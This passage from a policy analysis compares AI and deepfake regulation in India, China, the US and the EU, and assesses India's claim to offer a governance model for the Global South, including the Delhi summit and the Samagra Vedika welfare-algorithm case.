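- 36 hours instead of 72 for other complaints that ask for removal.

The politician in the bank video could use the two-hour route, because it covers impersonation through altered images.

The penalty fits social networks better than it fits the chatbot company. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* explains that an intermediary that ignores the rules risks losing its immunity for what users post. But the Guidelines' committee recognised that the chatbot company may have no such immunity. If it has none, punishing it would require criminal law or another statute.

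### China's and India's rules side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Point | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion | Nothing specific to AI |
| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Realistic images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Required where content could mislead; users can request a copy without it | Required on all permitted synthetic content |
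| Hidden label | Metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number | Permanent metadata or a similar marker, where technically feasible |
| Platforms' checks | Platforms inspect metadata and look for traces of AI | Large platforms collect and verify users' declarations |
| User's identity | The provider must verify it | No general duty to verify it |
| Removal | "Promptly", with a report to the authorities | Within 2, 3 or 36 hours, depending on the complaint or order |
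| Main sanction | Fines under other laws, or suspension of the service | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

India and China have similar labelling rules, though India is stricter about visible labels. Their content rules differ far more. India's rules target deception, sexual abuse and other unlawful material, and none of them obliges a chatbot to promote the government's ideology. A labelled cartoon video mocking the prime minister is lawful in India unless it breaks some other law, while a Chinese provider would have to stop a similar video about Xi Jinping.

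The amendments nevertheless gave the Indian government considerable power over speech. The three-hour deadline applies to all unlawful content, including material not made with AI, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*. Officials can order removals without going to court first, and some orders concern political posts that officials consider a threat to public order. Deleting the post is the safest choice for a platform, because it has hardly any time to ask a lawyer whether an order is valid and risks losing its immunity if it refuses.

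The case for speed is also strong. A fake announcement about banks could start a run on deposits in an afternoon, so a 36-hour deadline would be too late. The two-hour limit is easiest to justify for nude images and impersonation, because the victim can usually explain the problem at once. A three-hour limit is much harder to defend for disputed political speech, because the platform has to make a legal judgement and a wrongly deleted post may have lost its audience by the time a court restores it.

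### US federal policy from 2023 to 2026

The US has no federal approval process for the chatbot either. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went furthest towards oversight, requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a plan to remove barriers to AI development. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government use of AI and international policy, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. The plan directs federal agencies and creates no general duties for AI companies.

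State legislatures have been much more active. *2026全球AI立法大变局* (刘 and 李, 2026) reports more than 1,500 AI bills before them in 2026. One California law, due to apply from August 2026, requires large image and video generators to embed hidden marks in their output and to offer users a visible label. These requirements are similar to China's.

Trump tried to curb state AI laws with another executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's statute, so the chatbot company must keep obeying California's law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked for uniform federal rules in a legislative framework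 and, according to 刘 and 李, opposed a new federal regulator for AI.

No general federal law requires anyone to label the bank video or remove it by a deadline, although its maker might face a claim for fraud or defamation. But the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, whereas India allows two hours. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the US requirement.

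The EU relies more on labels. Under the AI Act's transparency rules, whose general start date was August 2026, providers must mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The disclosure duty does not cover private individuals who post deepfakes for personal reasons.

### Rules for the most capable models

The chatbot may run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information about them to the companies that build on them, and address copyright. Developers of models that pose systemic risk have additional duties. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Developers give it access voluntarily,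 and it cannot block a release.

US requirements are less clear. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said in July 2026 that the US had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now "regulating access to certain frontier models". IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports the remark but names no order, agency or model, so it does not establish that a binding rule existed. A government can restrict access through an export rule, which a company must obey, or through an agreement with the developer, which may carry no penalty.

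The legislative proposals of 2026 do not settle the matter. The White House framework of March was a request to Congress. On 23 July, four days after Krishnan's remark appeared, members of both parties introduced two bills that would go much further. As 刘 and 李 describe them, the Great American AI Act would let the commerce secretary stop or restrict a model if auditors found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to build in ways to slow, restrict or shut them down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Neither bill was law when Krishnan spoke, and Prabhakar and colleagues still found no comprehensive federal AI statute in mid-August.

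Krishnan cited the American example to argue that India also needed "safeguards and guardrails" for AI platforms. This was a marked change from the Guidelines of eight months earlier. IANS reported that the government still did not intend to copy either the EU's Act or the lighter approach the US had started with.

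## The claim that India offers a model for the Global South

Indian officials have declined to copy the EU or the US, and some think other developing countries could copy India. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* say that their balanced approach "could benefit countries in the Global South", the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific taken as a political group. Before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, MeitY's S. Krishnan spoke of programmes, playbooks and standards that other countries could reuse, according to Communications Today's *Krishnan pitches AI Summit as Global South blueprint for AI governance*.

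### Who makes the claim, and why

Supporters of India's approach argue that it suits a typical developing country, which buys its AI from foreign companies and has few officials able to inspect it. A statute like the EU's would be expensive to enforce there, US federal policy would leave people with little protection, and China's rules come with political censorship. Supporters see India's approach as a middle path, in which the state subsidises computing power, builds safeguards into shared digital systems and makes binding rules only for specific harms. They can also point to Aadhaar and UPI, which already serve hundreds of millions of people at low cost.

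Carnegie Endowment (2023) raised the possibility of an Indian alternative two years before the Guidelines. Its most visible advocate now is Amlan Mohanty, a policy researcher and, according to *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025), a lead author of the Guidelines. In *India Charts Middle Path on AI Rules as Model for Global South*, Mohanty describes a light-touch framework in which the government still steps in on specific risks such as deepfakes, and suggests that other countries could follow it.

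Vijayakumar, a consultant at the New Delhi research institute RIS, reviewed the AI policies of nine countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Qatar, and concluded that backing an India-led model centred on development may serve the Global South best. Two directors of Delhi's Centre for Communication Governance attach conditions in *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (Hindustan Times, 2026). They want India to promote datasets in local languages, fair pay for the gig workers who label data, and redress when AI makes unexplained decisions about welfare.

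The critics mostly accept that developing countries need a different approach. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, agrees that rules from richer countries rarely work well in states with less capacity, but argues that years of Indian talk about a "third way" have produced few concrete rules. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* objects to treating the Global South as one bloc, because India, Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates compete for the same investment. Mishra (2026), in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, finds it hard to reconcile India's language of digital sovereignty with its pursuit of money from large US technology companies.

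People who call India a model do not always make clear what the model includes. In Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026), Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, was talking about adoption of the technology, not its regulation. The regulatory part also keeps changing. India added binding labelling rules three months after the Guidelines, and in September 2026 Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) presented future Indian legislation as a possible example for emerging economies. A government that copied India's "no separate law" position in 2025 would have adopted a policy that India was about to reconsider.

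### How much of it is Indian?

The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, published *State of AI Governance, 2024* seven months before the Guidelines. The report compares the US, the EU, China and India on five criteria: transparency and accountability, innovation, geopolitics, societal wellbeing and the state's capacity to govern. The EU had the most comprehensive measures on transparency and wellbeing. The US favoured the market and keeping its lead over China, while China combined tight control with heavy investment. India had few general rules but was spending on its own models and computing power. The think tank acknowledges that its ratings are partly subjective.

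India looks distinctive in that group partly because the other three are so different. The UK also relies on sector regulators. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan and Singapore use coordination and industry guidance extensively, and even Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies. *Astra* (2026), a paper on AI safety in India, recommends Singapore's framework as a reference for Indian developers because its instructions are practical. India's use of voluntary measures therefore follows richer countries at least as much as it leads poorer ones.

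Other countries also provide public computing power. India has 38,231 subsidised graphics processors (GPUs), according to the Guidelines. Vaishnaw said in January 2026 that users paid about a third of the global price for them (News On AIR, *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach*, 2026). Japan's ABCI 3.0, a single public machine, has 6,128 advanced GPUs, or about 50 per million people, compared with about 26 per million in India, although the chips differ and the comparison is rough. Singapore has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training.

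India's method of providing GPUs may be more useful to other countries as a model than the number of GPUs it has provided. Mohanty (2026), in *AI Governance in South Asia*, proposes the method as a template. The government approves private providers and subsidises access to their GPUs, so it does not have to buy and run the machines itself. A smaller country could try this, but it would need willing providers and a budget; the IndiaAI Mission began with about $1.2 billion.

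India's work on languages is also unusually extensive. Its Bhashini platform hosts more than 350 AI language models across 22 official languages. Bhutan and Sri Lanka share this priority and are pursuing similar work for their own languages, but few countries have to manage so many.

Digital public infrastructure and the techno-legal approach are arguably the most distinctively Indian parts of the model. The committee argued that poorer countries could run AI services more cheaply on top of such infrastructure. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have already used MOSIP, open-source identity software from an institute in Bengaluru. But a country can adopt the software without adopting India's AI policy, and an identity system does not determine who is responsible when an algorithm makes a mistake. Public infrastructure also does not guarantee independence from foreign companies. AI Now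 points out that Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate payments on UPI.

### What the Delhi summit agreed

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was the first in its series held in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the US and China, had endorsed the final declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

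The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven themes, from skills and science to energy use, but creates no obligations. In it, governments "take note" of voluntary projects or recognise their value. The declaration does not name the Guidelines, and the passage closest to them is about the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. China and the EU endorsed this wording while keeping their binding rules, so their support is not a sign that they have adopted India's approach.

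The lack of obligations probably helped India get so many endorsements. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, rejected centralised oversight of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* says the US endorsement may be a sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation, even though it opposes binding international rules.

Leading AI companies made their own voluntary commitments to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. The second commitment could matter a good deal to someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice in a language its developer has barely tested. Nolan quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was glad there were any commitments at all, and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that the official outcome left out child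 safety, national security and loss of control.

The most practical result may be the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias. CPPR's *India AI Summit* explains that countries can use these within their own legal frameworks and that India will host a small secretariat. A regulator in Kenya, for example, could test a system with a tool from the Commons and then apply Kenyan law. The tools are useful, but they work equally well for governments that reject India's approach to regulation.

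Some African experts doubted that the summit would change global governance, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026). On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Mishra thought this weakened India's claim to offer an independent alternative. Joining may have been sensible industrial policy, but it makes it harder to present India as equally distant from Washington and Beijing.

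### What other developing countries have chosen

Little evidence so far suggests that other governments have copied the Guidelines, though they are only a year old and officials can borrow ideas without saying so. The best case for Indian influence is in South Asia. In February 2026, Mohanty found that India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan had no separate AI law and relied on existing laws and soft law. However, the five countries had published their strategies, some only in draft, between 2018 and 2025. They may have reached similar conclusions because they faced similar constraints.

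Other developing countries have chosen binding rules or drafted stricter ones.

| Country | Instrument | Legal position | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Decree implementing its AI law | Binding, September 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive uses of AI and protects vulnerable groups |
| Vietnam | AI law | Passed in December 2025, in force from March 2026 | Sets duties according to risk |
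| Kyrgyzstan | Digital Code | Binding, 2025 | Lets people object to automated decisions and appeal; requires risk assessments |
| Ethiopia | Data protection proclamation | Binding, 2024 | Lets people contest solely automated decisions and ask for a human |
| Brazil | AI bill | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the lower house | Combines risk-based duties with rights for people affected |
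| Bangladesh | Draft AI policy | Not binding, 2024 | Proposes strict oversight of high-risk systems |

Brazil is the most important comparison because, like India, it is a large democracy that wants more influence over AI. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) presents Brazil's rights-based approach as evidence that strong regulation need not come from rich countries. Brazil and India signed an agreement at the Delhi summit, which suggests that they can cooperate on technology without agreeing on how to regulate it.

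China is making its own offer to the same countries. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. This would give members a standing institution, whereas India has mainly offered shared tools and experience. In October 2026 India was one of ten pilot countries in an initiative of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and was sharing its model of computing power, open data and digital infrastructure there, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). Governments can accept help from both countries, and China endorsed the Delhi declaration.

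### What soft law has achieved so far

Whether such a model would serve people in developing countries depends partly on how well soft law works there. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assesses 135 countries and jurisdictions using 38 indicators. It combines questionnaires about government policies, civil society and official misuse of AI, answered by researchers in each country, with outside data on conditions such as the rule of law. Government policy accounts for 60% of a country's score before a penalty for AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy.

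Global South countries are catching up proportionally in the number of topics their policies cover. Their average rose from 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition to 4.7, while the Global North's rose from 8.2 to 11.1. But the policy covering a topic was non-binding in 78% of cases in the Global South, compared with 42% in the North. Adams and colleagues call this a "governance asymmetry" because governments have adopted the language of responsible AI without the legal means to enforce it.

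Putting policies into practice was also a problem. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. The most common activities were training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had held, whereas only 28 had independent oversight bodies. These figures suggest that publishing principles is not enough, but they do not prove that soft law causes weak implementation, since a government short of money may also struggle to enforce a statute.

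The North's lead in binding rules should also be interpreted with some caution. Of 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition, 51 came from the EU's AI Act, which the index counts separately for each member state it assesses. The EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses. The data end in September 2025, so the index does not assess India's Guidelines or labelling rules.

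### The Samagra Vedika case

The index lists India among 35 countries where there was credible evidence that the government had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks. The list also includes the UK, the US and Germany, and the researchers warn that misuse is easier to document in more open countries. Still, India's inclusion raises the question of who protects people from the government's own systems. The Guidelines give practical advice to industry and regulators but do little to answer it.

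Pattanaik cites Samagra Vedika, a platform in the southern Indian state of Telangana that combined official records to check who was entitled to subsidised food. It wrongly matched a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials trusted the result, and the family lost its rice. Thousands of other families were also cut off and had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify.

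Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the Supreme Court had ordered officials to make field checks of cancelled ration cards. Of the first 205,734 applications they rechecked, 15,471 (about 7.5%) came from people entitled to the food. A small error rate can leave many people hungry when a state applies a system to its whole population, and that scale is one of the main attractions of India's digital infrastructure.

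Pattanaik argues that almost all of India's AI rules are aimed at platforms and private companies, and that no rule required an official to explain or review the widow's case. He wants an AI law that builds on India's digital infrastructure, adopts the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business.

India's constitution does bind the state more tightly than it binds private employers, and the Supreme Court did intervene. But a court order that comes years later does not make up for the meals a family has missed. The data protection Act also lets the central government exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order. Under the EU's Act, an AI system that decides eligibility for essential public benefits is high-risk, and a public authority will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Those duties have not taken effect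 either, but they address the right problem.

### Can a country with few regulators do more?

Supporters of India's approach can reply that a right does little good if nobody can enforce it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reviews critics' arguments that EU-style rules fit developing countries badly because their economies, social norms and enforcement capacity differ from the EU's. *Astra* also notes that the EU's AI Act requires strong institutions. A country with few technical officials could spend years preparing for conformity assessments while ordinary complaints went unanswered.

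Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, disputes part of this explanation in a foreword to the index. He argues that developing countries lack bargaining power more than legal skill, because they depend on technology, standards and capital from elsewhere. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme gives more weight to shortages of money, infrastructure and technical staff in another foreword. Both explanations are probably right, and both pose a problem for India's model as well as the EU's.

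India's approach needs capable institutions too. It relies on financial and telecoms regulators that many smaller countries cannot match. India can also obtain voluntary promises more easily because companies want access to its large market. Fiji and the Gambia endorsed the same Delhi declaration, but a company that ignored a request from either would have much less to lose.

A small state could begin with a few binding duties that cost little to supervise. It could require ministries to publish a list of the automated systems they use, tell people when a system has affected a benefit, and have an official review the case before cutting off food or money. These duties would not require a full EU-style regime. Only 18% of countries in the index require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems, so publishing the list alone would put the state ahead of most others.
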